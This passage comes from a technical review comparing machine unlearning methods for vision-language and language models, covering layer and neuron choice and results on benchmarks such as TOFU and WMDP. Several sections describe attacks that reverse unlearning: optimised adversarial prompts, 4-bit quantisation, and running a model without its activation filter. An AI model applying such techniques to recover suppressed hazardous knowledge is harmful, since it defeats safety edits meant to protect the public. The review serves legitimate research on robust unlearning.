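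| MMBench (general image tasks) | 63.0% | 60.0% |

MME perception tests skills such as recognising objects, colours and scenes. Scores fell for all ten people removed, by 12.5% on average, with the largest drop, about 20%, for Lady Gaga. Cai and colleagues describe the edited models as comparable to the original, which is fair for GQA but overstates their performance on MME perception.

SLUG left LLaVA's language model unchanged, and the paper reports no tests that asked about the celebrities without showing a photo. The result therefore covers only naming people from their faces, which is just one way to test what LLaVA knows about them.

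Other research suggests that editing one part of a vision-language model is unlikely to remove everything it knows about a person. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tests MMUnlearner, a method that updates selected parameters in a model's language part, its vision part or both. The best version depended on the task and the model's size, and changing both parts wasn't consistently better than changing one. The study concludes that the information about a person's identity that remained after unlearning was not concentrated in either part or in one subset of parameters.

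Cai and colleagues always asked for the name with the same wording, so their results can't show whether a differently worded question would have recovered it. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) puts SLUG and other methods through a harder test, with paraphrased questions and attacks that add information to the prompt.

### The avocado chair

Removing a concept can also damage the simpler concepts it combines. Cai and colleagues had Stable Diffusion generate 500 pictures of an avocado chair, an object rarely found outside generated pictures, and used them as the forget set. SLUG removed the avocado chair, but the model also became worse at drawing ordinary avocados and chairs.

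The SLUG paper suggests that the model treats an avocado chair as "avocado" plus "chair", so removing the combination weakens both. This is plausible, and it would be a problem for many real requests. For example, a company might want a model to forget a character in a red metal suit without forgetting suits, metal or the colour red. SLUG did remove Iron Man without obvious harm to the other pictures shown, so the problem may depend on how strongly the model has learned the combination as a single concept.

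SLUG's general retain set probably contains few avocados, so it offers little protection here. A retain set with many pictures of avocados and chairs might have led SLUG to choose a different layer or a smaller step, but the paper doesn't include this experiment.

### What survives compression and hostile prompts

Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and this rounding can undo some unlearning edits. Cai and colleagues used SLUG to remove a person from Stable Diffusion at 16-bit precision, then loaded the model at 8-bit precision. In the pictures they show, the model still did not generate the person. They also report that attempts to recreate the person by combining ordinary prompts failed, again with a few pictures as evidence.

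Ranjan and colleagues reported that after SLUG, storing CLIP at 8-bit or 4-bit precision raised the share of forgotten images it matched to the right caption by less than one percentage point. These numbers need some caution because, on CIFAR-10, 8-bit storage lowered retained accuracy by almost exactly 1% of its value for all five methods compared, and separate measurements would normally vary more than that.

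SLUG does much worse against prompts that an attacker has optimised with access to the model's weights. Cai and colleagues removed nudity and churches from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then used two published attacks to try to bring them back. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| | Nudity, SLUG | Nudity, ESD | Church, SLUG | Church, ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.90% | 20.42% | 4% | 14% |
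| First attack | 76.76% | 69.71% | 46% | 56% |
| Second attack | 90.32% | 76.05% | 80% | 60% |

SLUG looks better than ESD for both concepts without an attack, but worse for both under the second attack. A low score on ordinary prompts is therefore a poor guide to how well an edit will resist attempts to reverse it.

The high success rates are good evidence that SLUG suppressed these concepts rather than erased them. The concepts could be recovered without retraining the model. The image-generating network, which SLUG leaves unchanged, could still draw a church. ESD's rates are also high, so this weakness isn't specific to editing one layer.

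### Limits that the developers acknowledge

Cai and colleagues have no theory of when or why changing a single layer works. They don't claim that SLUG completely erases anything, and they say its resistance to relearning needs further study. Their paper doesn't test relearning, so it can't show how quickly CLIP would recognise a removed person again after a little retraining.

The SLUG paper also didn't apply the method to LLMs. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, 2026) later adapted SLUG to LLMs, but chose which transformer layer to edit by comparing how the model represents different languages, instead of using SLUG's importance and alignment scores.

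## How many transformer layers must change in a language model

Changing one transformer layer can make an LLM stop repeating some facts, but the methods that do so with the least damage usually change several. Papers' layer counts are hard to compare because "one layer" can mean either the only layer whose weights change or the layer where a method measures its loss while changing the weights of several layers.

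### SLUG on Llama 3.1

Li and colleagues adapted SLUG for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, by letting the method change one whole transformer layer. When they edited layer 9, accuracy fell to 0% on both the forget set and the retain set. When they edited layer 30, close to the output, the model failed to forget.

A score of 0% is more a sign of a broken model than of removed knowledge, because the questions come from a translated version of MMLU, on which guessing alone would score about 25%.

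Li and colleagues chose layers by comparing languages rather than by using SLUG's own rule, so these results don't test that rule. Their comparison pointed to layers 8 to 23 in this model. Within that range, they recommend an early layer for some methods and a deeper one for SLUG. The exact choice matters a lot, since layer 9 is inside the range and still failed badly.

### RMU and three separate choices

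*The WMDP Benchmark* introduced an older method along with its questions on hazardous knowledge. The method is called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It works on hidden states, the vectors that a model holds for each token after each layer. RMU picks a random direction u and trains the model to move its hidden states on forget text towards that direction, while keeping those on retain text where they were. At a chosen layer ℓ, it minimises

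γ ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(retain) − h_original(retain)‖²

averaged over the tokens in each set. Here h is the hidden state after layer ℓ, c sets how far along u the forget states should go, and γ and α weight the two aims. The later layers then receive a vector they can't use.

RMU measures this loss at layer ℓ but changes the weights of that layer and the two before it. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) similarly measures the loss at layer 7 for WMDP and changes only the feed-forward output matrices in layers 5 to 7. A researcher designing such a method has to decide where to measure the loss, which weights to change, and in how many layers.

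Li and colleagues also tested RMU at two depths. They used high-school chemistry as the forget set and history and law as the retain set. They trained on English, Spanish and Portuguese, and also tested other languages.

| Accuracy | Before | RMU at layer 2 | RMU at layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, English | 86% | 2% | 86% |
| History and law, English | 84% | 63% | 84% |
| History and law, German | 58% | 1% | 58% |

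At layer 2, RMU badly damaged the model's performance in languages that were not in RMU's training data. At layer 30 it did almost nothing. Li and colleagues argue that earlier layers have already retrieved the knowledge by layer 30, but the push may also have been too weak. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) point to Adaptive RMU, a variant that scales the push to the length of each hidden state and also works at later layers.

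### TULIP: a different layer for each answer

RMU uses the same layer for the whole forget set. To test whether one layer can suit every fact, Kim and colleagues moved hidden states from one model to another.

Researchers trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU's invented authors. They trained the target model on all the authors and the other model, called the oracle, on all but the 5% in the forget set. They gave both models the same question and partial answer. At a chosen layer, they replaced the oracle's hidden state for the last token with the target model's, then ran the oracle's remaining layers.

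Without this graft, the oracle still predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, because much of an answer repeats the question or follows from grammar. With the graft, it predicted all of them correctly. The oracle's own later layers contained no information about these authors, so the missing information must have come from the grafted vector.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the model produces an answer in two stages. The layers up to some point form the answer in the hidden state, and the remaining layers only read it out, which even a model without the knowledge can do. They argue that unlearning should disrupt the first stage and leave the second alone.

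The boundary between the stages is the earliest layer where the graft works and continues to work at every later layer. It varied widely between answer tokens. This variation is more informative than the perfect score, because the hidden state at the last layer nearly determines the next token, so a graft there would work almost automatically. The boundary marks where the model finishes forming an answer, which isn't necessarily where it stores the fact, since any earlier layer could have contributed.

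#### Finding the boundary without an oracle

A developer who had the oracle would not need to unlearn anything, so TULIP estimates the boundary without it, using the logit lens, a technique for reading a model's hidden states as words. The logit lens takes the hidden state after a given layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final step, which turns a vector into a score for every token.

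Suppose the correct next token is "Ameen", and the logit lens gives these top tokens:

| After layer | Top token |
|---|---|
| 17 | the |
| 18 | Ameen |
| 19 | Khan |
| 20 | Ameen |
| 21 to 32 | Ameen |

In this invented example, TULIP sets the boundary at layer 20 because the match at layer 18 didn't last. Kim and colleagues compared the estimates with the boundaries they had found using the oracle, and the logit lens did better than two similar tools that need their own training.

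#### The edit

The model's final step holds one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a hidden state that points towards a token's vector gives that token a high score. TULIP tries to remove this match at the boundary. For each answer token t, it minimises

cos(h, w_t)²

where h is the normalised hidden state at the boundary and w_t is the vector for t. The square matters. The loss is smallest when the two vectors are at right angles, so the hidden state neither favours the token nor opposes it. Gradient ascent has no such stopping point. A second term keeps the hidden states on the retain set close to their original values at every layer.

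TULIP picks one layer per token for measuring the loss, but it changes many layers. A loss measured at layer 20 can change the weights of layers 1 to 20, and the loss for another token may be measured at layer 27. TULIP is therefore evidence for choosing carefully where to measure the loss, but it doesn't show that changing one layer is enough.

#### Results on invented facts

TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with the oracle. A value near 1 means the test found almost no difference. The table gives average results for Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU and Llama-2-7B on PISTOL, a benchmark of invented business contracts. NPO trains a model to give the forget answers a lower probability than the original model did. LUNAR moves activations towards those that normally make the model decline to answer.

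| Method | TOFU, 1% of authors | TOFU, 5% | TOFU, 10% | PISTOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LUNAR | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| TULIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

TULIP's lead is large here, and on TOFU it also kept the model's other answers as well as any rival did. Part of the decline from left to right comes from the test itself, which can detect smaller differences in the 10% set, with 400 questions, than in the 1% set, with 40.

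TULIP did less well on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. With 10% of the authors to forget, it scored 0.16 and LUNAR scored 0.37.

LUNAR's edit is the closest in size to SLUG's among these methods, because it changes only the output matrix of one feed-forward block. On the 5% set, it did better than RMU on average, but its score varied greatly between runs (standard deviation 0.41). Changing one matrix can sometimes be enough to stop a model from giving invented facts it has learned, but LUNAR does this by teaching the model to decline, which differs from behaving like a model that never learned them.

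One TOFU question asks for the name of a geology author born in Karachi. The right answer is Hina Ameen. After LUNAR, the model answered that the name was not provided. After TULIP, it answered Anaya Jehangir, the same wrong answer as the oracle.

#### Does choosing a layer for each token help?

Kim and colleagues also applied TULIP's loss at the same layer for every token. The best fixed layer was close to the output, but it still did worse than choosing a layer for each token. Moving the loss a few layers before or after each estimated boundary also reduced forget quality.

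They then used the same choice of layers with other methods. RMU's forget quality rose from 0.09 to 0.39, and NPO's from 0.39 to 0.55. Each comparison comes from a single run, and NPO's scores on this set varied a lot between runs. The gain in retained knowledge is more convincing. NPO's retained performance rose from 0.86 to 0.95, and two other methods that had updated the whole model improved by similar amounts.

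TULIP's edits survived rephrased questions and storage at 8-bit precision. At 4-bit precision, its forget quality fell from 0.89 to 0.30, below the scores of RMU and LUNAR. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit to a single direction is too localised to survive such coarse rounding. They did not run a relearning test.

### FOM-UL: adding layers until the model forgets

FOM-UL, the method in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, starts by changing a few layers and adds more if they aren't enough. It scores each transformer layer by dividing the length of its forget gradient by that of its retain gradient, which favours layers that matter more to the forget set. The paper shares its lead author with RAZOR, the multi-layer successor to SLUG.

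FOM-UL computes the scores once, from a small sample of data. It then trains the highest-scoring layers to raise the loss on the forget set, move the model's predictions on forget prompts away from the original ones, and keep the loss on the retain set low. After training, it measures how much forget text the model still reproduces. If that amount is too high, FOM-UL adds the next layer in the ranking and trains again.

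*Forgetting Only What Matters* doesn't give the final number of layers, listing it only as "auto". The number can't be inferred from the stopping rule either. The example threshold is an overlap of 0.05 with the original text, but the final model's score is equivalent to an overlap of 0.124, so FOM-UL should have kept adding layers if that threshold applied.

An experiment with fixed numbers of layers is more useful. It used Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU questions about world facts. The memorisation and retained knowledge scores below both measure overlap with the reference text on a scale of 0 to 100. Memorisation should be low and retained knowledge high.

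| Layers changed | Memorisation | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 29.0 |
| 1 | 23.5 | 28.5 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 28.9 |
| 4 | 14.2 | 29.1 |
| 8 | 13.0 | 29.0 |
| 12 | 12.8 | 28.0 |
| The first 4 | 48.0 | 20.5 |
| FOM-UL's own choice | 12.4 | 29.0 |

Changing one well-chosen layer achieved about three-quarters of FOM-UL's full reduction. Changing four to eight layers achieved most of the rest, and changing twelve brought almost no further forgetting. The first four layers were a poor choice on both measures. Eight layers is half of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 but only a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's, so the number needed can't be assumed to carry over to the larger model.

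FOM-UL changes only some of the weights in those layers. *Forgetting Only What Matters* reports a total of 7 million changed weights for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of training the attention or feed-forward matrices, because a single attention projection in that model has nearly 17 million weights.

Some of the other results also need caution. Each of the eight models compared has the same averages for news articles as for Harry Potter books on all four measures, which two such different datasets would not normally produce.

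#### What happens after rounding

Storing a model at lower precision can return a weight to its old value if unlearning moved it only slightly. FOM-UL is meant to avoid this by making larger changes in fewer places. At 4-bit precision, 5.6% of the weights it changed had moved by at least half a rounding step, compared with 0.7% for gradient ascent on the whole model.

That is an advantage over gradient ascent, but rounding still undid part of the forgetting. The table compares FOM-UL to the combination of SURE and NPO, which also changes only selected parts of the model.

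| Precision | Memorisation, FOM-UL | Memorisation, SURE with NPO | Retained, FOM-UL | Retained, SURE with NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 12.4 | 16.0 | 29.0 | 19.6 |
| 8-bit | 20.4 | 20.6 | 24.3 | 18.4 |
| 4-bit | 24.4 | 24.2 | 20.4 | 18.0 |

FOM-UL's memorisation score almost doubled at 4-bit precision, and its lead over SURE disappeared. Its membership-inference score also moved well past that of a retrained model, a sign that the forgotten examples looked unusually unfamiliar.

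Kim and colleagues attribute TULIP's failure at 4-bit precision to a localised edit, while the FOM-UL paper attributes its method's resistance to rounding to a localised edit. They probably mean different things by "localised". TULIP targets one direction in the hidden state and can spread small changes over many layers, whereas FOM-UL makes larger changes to fewer weights. Whether an edit survives rounding depends on how far each weight moves, which can't be determined from the number of layers changed.

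### Toxic language needs more layers

The number of layers that must change may also depend on what is being removed. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, removed toxic language from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. An approach like RMU's reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%, so they designed a loss that acts at several layers.

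The method first trains a simple classifier at each chosen layer to recognise toxic text from the hidden state of its last token. Each classifier gives a direction that separates toxic text from other text. The method then trains the language model until its hidden states on toxic text are at right angles to these directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions differed a lot between layers, and most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Removing one direction at one layer may therefore leave toxicity in a different form at other layers.

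The main version changes nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model. Atil and colleagues also tried smaller groups in Llama-3.1-8B. Changing one or two layers left toxicity near its original level. Changing three or more reduced it further on average, although adding a layer didn't always help. The choice of layers mattered nearly as much as the number, and the best groups tended to include middle and late layers.

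This contrasts with FOM-UL, where changing one layer produced most of the effect. Atil and colleagues argue that a tendency to write abusive text may be more spread out than a set of invented facts. But the experiments used different models and losses. Adding a layer to the toxicity method also adds a place where it measures the loss, so the ablation can't show whether the improvement came from changing more weights or from acting on more hidden states.

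### KUDA: choosing layers by causal tracing

Causal tracing, unlike gradient scores, measures which parts of a model matter while it recalls a fact. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to choose layers for unlearning.

Causal tracing runs the model three times. For example, a model given the prompt "The Space Needle is located in" might assign "Seattle" a probability of 80% in the first run. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the input words, and the probability falls to 10%. In the third, the researcher keeps the noise but restores one activation to its value from the first run. If the probability rises to 40%, the causal effect of that activation is 30 percentage points. Repeating the third run for every layer gives a map of where the model recovers the answer.

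Fang and colleagues do this separately for attention and feed-forward blocks. They average the effects over prompts and token positions and list the layers whose feed-forward blocks score highest. They then start from the middle of the list and move deeper until they find a group of neighbouring layers with more than half its members on the list. In their ablation, this picked layers 6 to 9.

KUDA computes its loss at the last of these four layers and changes the feed-forward output matrix in all of them. The loss pushes hidden states on forget text away from their original direction. Before each update, KUDA removes the parts of the gradient that would most affect the retained data.

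Tracing takes two to three hours per model, so Fang and colleagues run it once, on 1,000 general facts, and reuse the resulting map whatever knowledge KUDA is removing. They found similar patterns across datasets. But the map identifies layers that help with factual recall in general, so it can't show whether biosecurity facts are in other layers.

Kim and colleagues raise a deeper problem with this kind of experiment. The model in the third run already stores the fact, so restoring an activation in layer 6 may only give later layers what they need to retrieve "Seattle". Their graft avoids this by using an oracle that never learned the answer. A high causal effect is therefore good evidence that a layer takes part in recall, but weaker evidence that the layer's own weights store the fact.

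#### How much the choice of layers matters

Fang and colleagues compared layers 6 to 9 with other groups of layers. Changing middle layers (12 to 15) or deep layers (21 to 24) did not remove the target knowledge effectively. Groups between layers 4 and 9 consistently did well, with small differences in the balance between forgetting and retention. Causal tracing identified a good region, but a developer could have found it by trying a few groups.

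The comparison with RMU points the same way. RMU's developers chose its layers by trial. On Zephyr-7B, the usual model for WMDP, the results were close:

| Zephyr-7B | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8% | 43.8% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.2% | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| KUDA | 29.9% | 26.8% | 57.1% |

KUDA had a clearer lead on a newer model, Qwen-3-8B, where it lowered accuracy on the biology questions to 28.4%, compared with 36.5% for RMU. It also kept a higher MMLU score, 68.9% compared with RMU's 60.0%. KUDA also has a different loss and a filter on its gradients, so causal tracing may not be the reason for its better results.

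Kim and colleagues report much worse results for RMU on the same Zephyr model. Accuracy on the biology questions was 45.2% after RMU and 37.0% after TULIP, with MMLU scores of 51.2% and 52.8%. KUDA's scores are far better than TULIP's, but they are not directly comparable because the tests differed. Kim and colleagues used harmless biology texts as the retain set, which makes the task harder, while Fang and colleagues used Wikipedia text in their main test. When Fang and colleagues switched to closely related texts, RMU still lowered accuracy to 33.2%, so the retain set probably explains only part of the gap.

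Kim and colleagues' comparison may underestimate how well a fixed layer can work, because they searched only layers 20 to 25 for RMU on WMDP, even though other researchers have had success with a loss at layer 7.

### Why the studies disagree about depth

The methods differ in all three of the choices that "one layer" can hide:

| Method | Where it measures the loss | Which weights change | Transformer layers changed |
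|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | One fixed layer | That layer and the two before it | 3 |
| LUNAR | One feed-forward block | That block's output matrix | 1 |
| TULIP | One layer for each answer token | Every layer up to that one | Varies, often many |
| FOM-UL | The model's output | Selected weights in high-scoring layers | Not stated; 4 to 8 worked well in a 16-layer model |
| Atil and colleagues, toxicity | Several layers | Those layers | 9 |
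| KUDA | The last of the chosen layers | Feed-forward output matrices | 4 |

These differences may explain why the KUDA and TULIP results seem to conflict. Fang and colleagues found that KUDA worked badly at deep layers, while TULIP's best fixed layer was close to the output. When KUDA measures its loss at layer 24, it can change only layers 21 to 24, whereas TULIP can change everything below the layer where it measures the loss. Measuring the loss at a late layer may work well as long as the method can change the earlier layers that form the answer.

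FOM-UL is harder to fit into this account because it succeeded with middle and late layers and did badly with early ones, possibly because its tests mostly measure the model's output. If late layers only read out an answer, changing them could keep the answer out of the text while leaving it in earlier hidden states. The model would then get a good memorisation score even though the answer was only suppressed.

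Li and colleagues checked their edited models for this with the logit lens and found that the answers had gone from the intermediate layers as well as the output. This is better evidence than output scores alone, but the logit lens can detect an answer only once it is in a form that the model's final step can read. It would miss knowledge that earlier layers hold in some other form.

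## Later methods that switch off or adjust neurons in language models

A transformer layer contains thousands of neurons, so changing a whole layer is an imprecise way to remove one phone number. Several methods edit individual neurons in language models instead. Selective pruning ranks neurons by how active they are. Other methods estimate each neuron's effect on the output, learn which neurons to switch off, or adjust a neuron without switching it off.

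### DEPN: the neurons behind a phone number

*DEPN* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for removing personal details that a model has memorised from its training text. The method estimates how much each feed-forward neuron raises the probability of the private text.

Suppose a neuron has activation β when the model predicts a phone number. DEPN raises the activation from zero to β in m equal steps (m is 20) and measures the slope of the number's log-probability at each step. Leaving out some details, the score is

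Score(n) = (β/m) Σⱼ ∂ log P(private text | activation = jβ/m) / ∂ activation

Adding up the slopes gives roughly the difference between the log-probability with the neuron on and with it off. If the number has a probability of 8% with the neuron on and 2% with it off, the score is about log 4, or 1.39. To handle several texts at once, DEPN finds the highest-scoring neurons for each text and zeroes the ones that appear for the most texts.

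DEPN scores neurons without using a retain set, so a neuron that helps the model write any phone number would score as highly as one that helps it write only one person's number. DEPN limits the damage only by zeroing few neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested DEPN on BERT-base, a small model that predicts masked words, after training it on emails from the energy company Enron. They zeroed 200 neurons, about 0.5% of the total, to remove 20 phone numbers. They also had a version of BERT that had not been trained on the emails.

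| Measure | Trained on the emails | After DEPN | Never trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of phone numbers | 15.74 | 9.78 | 1.58 |
| Perplexity on private sentences | 2.30 | 3.67 | 10.05 |
| Perplexity on other emails | 3.07 | 3.11 | 25.23 |

Exposure scores are logarithmic, so they are easier to read as ranks. The trained model typically ranked a real phone number in the top 1 in 55,000 of possible numbers. After DEPN, the rank fell to the top 1 in 880, compared with 1 in 3 for the model that had never seen the emails. DEPN made the phone numbers much harder to extract, but the model still ranked them well above most other possible numbers. For private sentences, DEPN closed less than a fifth of the perplexity gap between the trained model and the one that had never seen the emails.

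The paper's score for names is hard to interpret. It is supposed to be an average of reciprocal ranks, which can't exceed 1, but it was 1.21 before the edit and 1.15 afterwards.

DEPN took less than 5% of the time needed to train BERT on the emails. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example has much influence, lowered exposure further, to 3.12. But it took 181% of the usual training time and raised perplexity on other emails to 5.43. It also has to be in place before training starts.

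### Learning which neurons to switch off

Scoring neurons one at a time can miss a group that works together. If either of two neurons can supply a phone number without the other, switching off just one changes little, so both get low scores. In *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) avoid this by choosing all the neurons together.

They multiply each neuron's activation by a mask value, which should end up as 1 (on) or 0 (off). Ordinary training can't learn a switch with only two positions, because there is no slope to follow between them. The method therefore gives each neuron an adjustable number α and calculates a smooth stand-in for the switch:

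s = σ( (log α + log(u / (1 − u))) / β )

mask = min(1, max(0, s(ζ − γ) + γ))

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and the function σ maps its input to the same range. The constant β, which is unrelated to DEPN's β, controls how sharply s changes. The second line stretches s to the wider range from γ to ζ, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. With a range of −0.1 to 1.1, for example, an s of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, while an s of 0.95 becomes 1. Values in the middle stay between 0 and 1, so they have a gradient that training can use. After training, the method drops the random term.

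The model's own weights stay frozen. Training alternates between lowering the probability of the private tokens and lowering the ordinary loss on the text, with a penalty for each neuron that the mask switches off. This penalty limits the number of neurons switched off, whereas Forsaken's limits the total size of the changes.

Chen and colleagues used two sizes of the LLM GPT-Neo. The private details came from the Enron emails and from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The table gives memorisation accuracy, roughly the share of tokens that the model reproduces correctly.

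| Text | Parameters | Private details, before → after | Other information, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 125 million | 31.9% → 18.1% | 59.1% → 50.2% |
| Court cases | 1.3 billion | 63.3% → 20.0% | 80.0% → 74.7% |
| Enron emails | 125 million | 45.8% → 5.6% | 55.6% → 52.4% |
| Enron emails | 1.3 billion | 52.2% → 17.7% | 67.1% → 63.2% |

The mask removed far more private information than other information, although the loss of nearly nine points in the first row is substantial. An older unlearning method did worse on both measures for the emails with the smaller model. For the court cases, it removed less private information but preserved more of the other information. These results don't include a comparison with a model that was never trained on the private text, so some of the remaining accuracy may come from details that are easy to guess.

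In the court cases, switching off about 3.5% of neurons brought accuracy on private details close to zero, but accuracy on other information began to fall once more than 2% were switched off. Even in the smaller model, 2% to 3.5% is many hundreds of neurons, which is a small part of the network but too many to call a single place.

The two privacy methods also located neurons in different parts of the model. DEPN found about 80% of them in the last three of BERT's 12 layers once training was well under way. Chen and colleagues found them spread almost evenly across the layers of GPT-Neo, with a higher proportion in feed-forward blocks than in attention. The two studies used different models and different ways of choosing neurons, so the locations may depend on the selection method as much as on the memorized information.

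Chen and colleagues also compared masks for different kinds of private detail. Masks for two separate sets of dates overlapped heavily, while masks for dates and names overlapped less. They take this as evidence that privacy neurons are specific, but the neurons are specific to a category of detail. If many of the same neurons appear in the masks for two unrelated sets of dates, they probably help the model produce dates in general, and switching them off to protect one person could affect everyone else's dates too. In one of the paper's examples, the edited model wrote "the" in place of names.

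### Neuron Adjust: changing the activation instead of zeroing it

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, found two neurons in the language model Gemma-2b that respond to both programming keywords and numbers. Zeroing them to remove coding skill could also harm arithmetic. Instead of zeroing neurons, their method, Neuron Adjust, is designed to make them behave as they normally do on the retain set, the data for skills the model should keep.

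Neuron Adjust works on the pre-activation, the number a neuron calculates before applying the function f. In the lamp picture, this is the sensor's reading before it sets the brightness. The method records each neuron's pre-activations on the two datasets and summarises them as bell curves, with mean μ_f and standard deviation σ_f for the forget set, and μ_r and σ_r for the retain set. It then ranks neurons by μ_f − μ_r and adjusts the top few per cent.

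When the model is in use, Neuron Adjust checks each new reading v against the two curves. It calculates p_f and p_r, which measure how typical v is of the forget set and the retain set. If p_r is at least as high, it leaves the reading alone. Otherwise, with probability p_f / (p_f + p_r), it replaces v with a value that simplifies to

μ_r − σ_r (v − μ_f) / σ_f

This formula measures how far v is from the forget mean, then goes the same distance, in standard deviations, to the opposite side of the retain mean. Suppose a neuron averages 3 on code and 1 on maths, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and the goal is to forget code:

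| Reading | More typical of | Chance of a change | New value if changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Maths | 0% | – |
| 2.5 | Code | 73% | 1.5 |
| 4.0 | Code | 98% | 0.0 |

The method mirrors the readings so that the strongest signals for code become the weakest. For example, a reading of 4 is unusually high even for code. Moving it to the matching place on the maths curve would give 2, which is still fairly high, whereas mirroring it gives 0.

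#### The comparison with selective pruning

Li, Sun and Weng compared the two methods on Gemma-2b, Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b and Llama-3-70b. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. In each test they removed one skill, tried to keep the other, and measured general knowledge on MMLU. They adjusted 0.5%, 1.5% or 3% of the neurons.

| Task | Selective pruning | Neuron Adjust |
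|---|---|---|
| Forget maths, keep Python | Forgot maths and kept Python | Forgot more as the share of neurons rose, with a slight loss of Python |
| Forget Python, keep maths | Produced nonsense even with 0.01% of neurons pruned | Better than pruning |

In Llama-3-8b, 0.01% is only about 46 neurons. Li, Sun and Weng suggest that pruning fails because coding and maths share neurons. But sharing alone doesn't easily explain why the opposite task worked. The score for Python may have happened to pick a few neurons that the whole model depends on, as Pochinkov and Schoots suspected when pruning broke Llama 2. Neuron Adjust would be less likely to damage the model this way, because it keeps a neuron's activation within its usual range.

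The choice of retain set may also have worsened selective pruning's results. Pochinkov and Schoots compared code with a broad collection of general text, while here the only retained data were school maths problems. A neuron that matters for ordinary prose but not for these problems would have had little protection from pruning.

The result is good evidence that pruning can be fragile, but weaker evidence of how much better Neuron Adjust is in general, because Li, Sun and Weng ran each experiment three times and reported the best result. They also rate Neuron Adjust as only partly preserving a model's overall abilities.

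In tests that removed languages one at a time from Llama-3-8b, Neuron Adjust removed English, Spanish and Hindi fairly cleanly, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also caused a large loss in at least one other language. Adjusting each neuron separately can't remove one language cleanly if another uses the same neurons in the same way.

#### Blocking a region instead of a neuron

Neurons in a feed-forward block work together, so the same paper includes a second method, Key Space Detection, that uses all their activations at once. It defines a many-dimensional box around the activations that the forget set usually produces. If a new prompt's activations fall inside the box, the system stops the model and replies that the query is not valid.

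Many of the paper's best results come from this method. On Llama-3-70b, suppressing both skills lowered accuracy from 47.5% to 8.1% on maths and from 61.1% to 0.5% on Python, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 64.9% to 64.8%. But the model still has both skills, and the method works like a filter based on activations instead of words.

Neuron Adjust is also designed to suppress knowledge rather than remove it, and it has the same weakness. It runs alongside the model and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

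### SIMU: retraining only the chosen neurons

*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) uses a score like DEPN's to choose neurons in an LLM, but retrains them instead of zeroing them. A neuron is critical if its score is above a set fraction t of the highest score in its layer. The method then raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, using an optimiser that also estimates how sharply the loss curves. Within the feed-forward blocks, only the weights of critical neurons can change.

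Unlike the other methods, SIMU uses "neurons" to mean the coordinates of a feed-forward block's output, each of which mixes contributions from the block's inner neurons. In Llama-2-7B, each coordinate combines 11,008 of them. In the lamp picture, SIMU picks one component of the mixed colour, such as the amount of red, rather than individual lamps, and changes how much every lamp adds to it.

The number of critical neurons varied enormously between models:

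| Model | Benchmark | t | Critical neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | TOFU | 0.3 | 722 of 131,072 | 0.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | LUME | 0.1 | 1,870 of 131,072 | 1.4% |
| OLMo-1B | TOFU | 0.1 | 29,554 of 32,768 | 90.2% |
| OLMo-1B | LUME | 0.3 | 23,089 of 32,768 | 70.5% |

LUME is an unlearning benchmark with stories, invented personal details and real documents. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Llama stores the forget set in fewer neurons. They may be right, but the rule for selecting neurons could also create this difference, because one neuron with an extreme score raises the threshold for its whole layer, so almost no others pass.

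On TOFU, Agarwal and colleagues compared SIMU with the same training applied without the mask. The table gives the share of exact matches.

| Model | Method | Forget set | Retain set | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 85.3% | 85.8% | 86.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | Without the mask | 10.3% | 72.3% | 82.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | SIMU | 20.0% | 78.0% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-1B | None | 77.5% | 78.8% | 48.7% |
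| OLMo-1B | Without the mask | 22.8% | 78.0% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-1B | SIMU | 10.3% | 75.5% | 42.7% |

With SIMU, Llama kept more of the retain set but forgot less, and the paper's combined score hardly changed (0.7963, compared with 0.7957 without the mask). OLMo forgot more and kept slightly less of the retain set. The benefit was clearer on LUME, where Llama's combined score rose from 0.607 to 0.659.

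It isn't clear how much the chosen neurons contributed, because SIMU also retrains the attention blocks. In Llama-2-7B, the attention matrices have about 2.1 billion weights and the 722 critical neurons have about 8 million, so more than 99% of the weights that SIMU can change are in the attention blocks.

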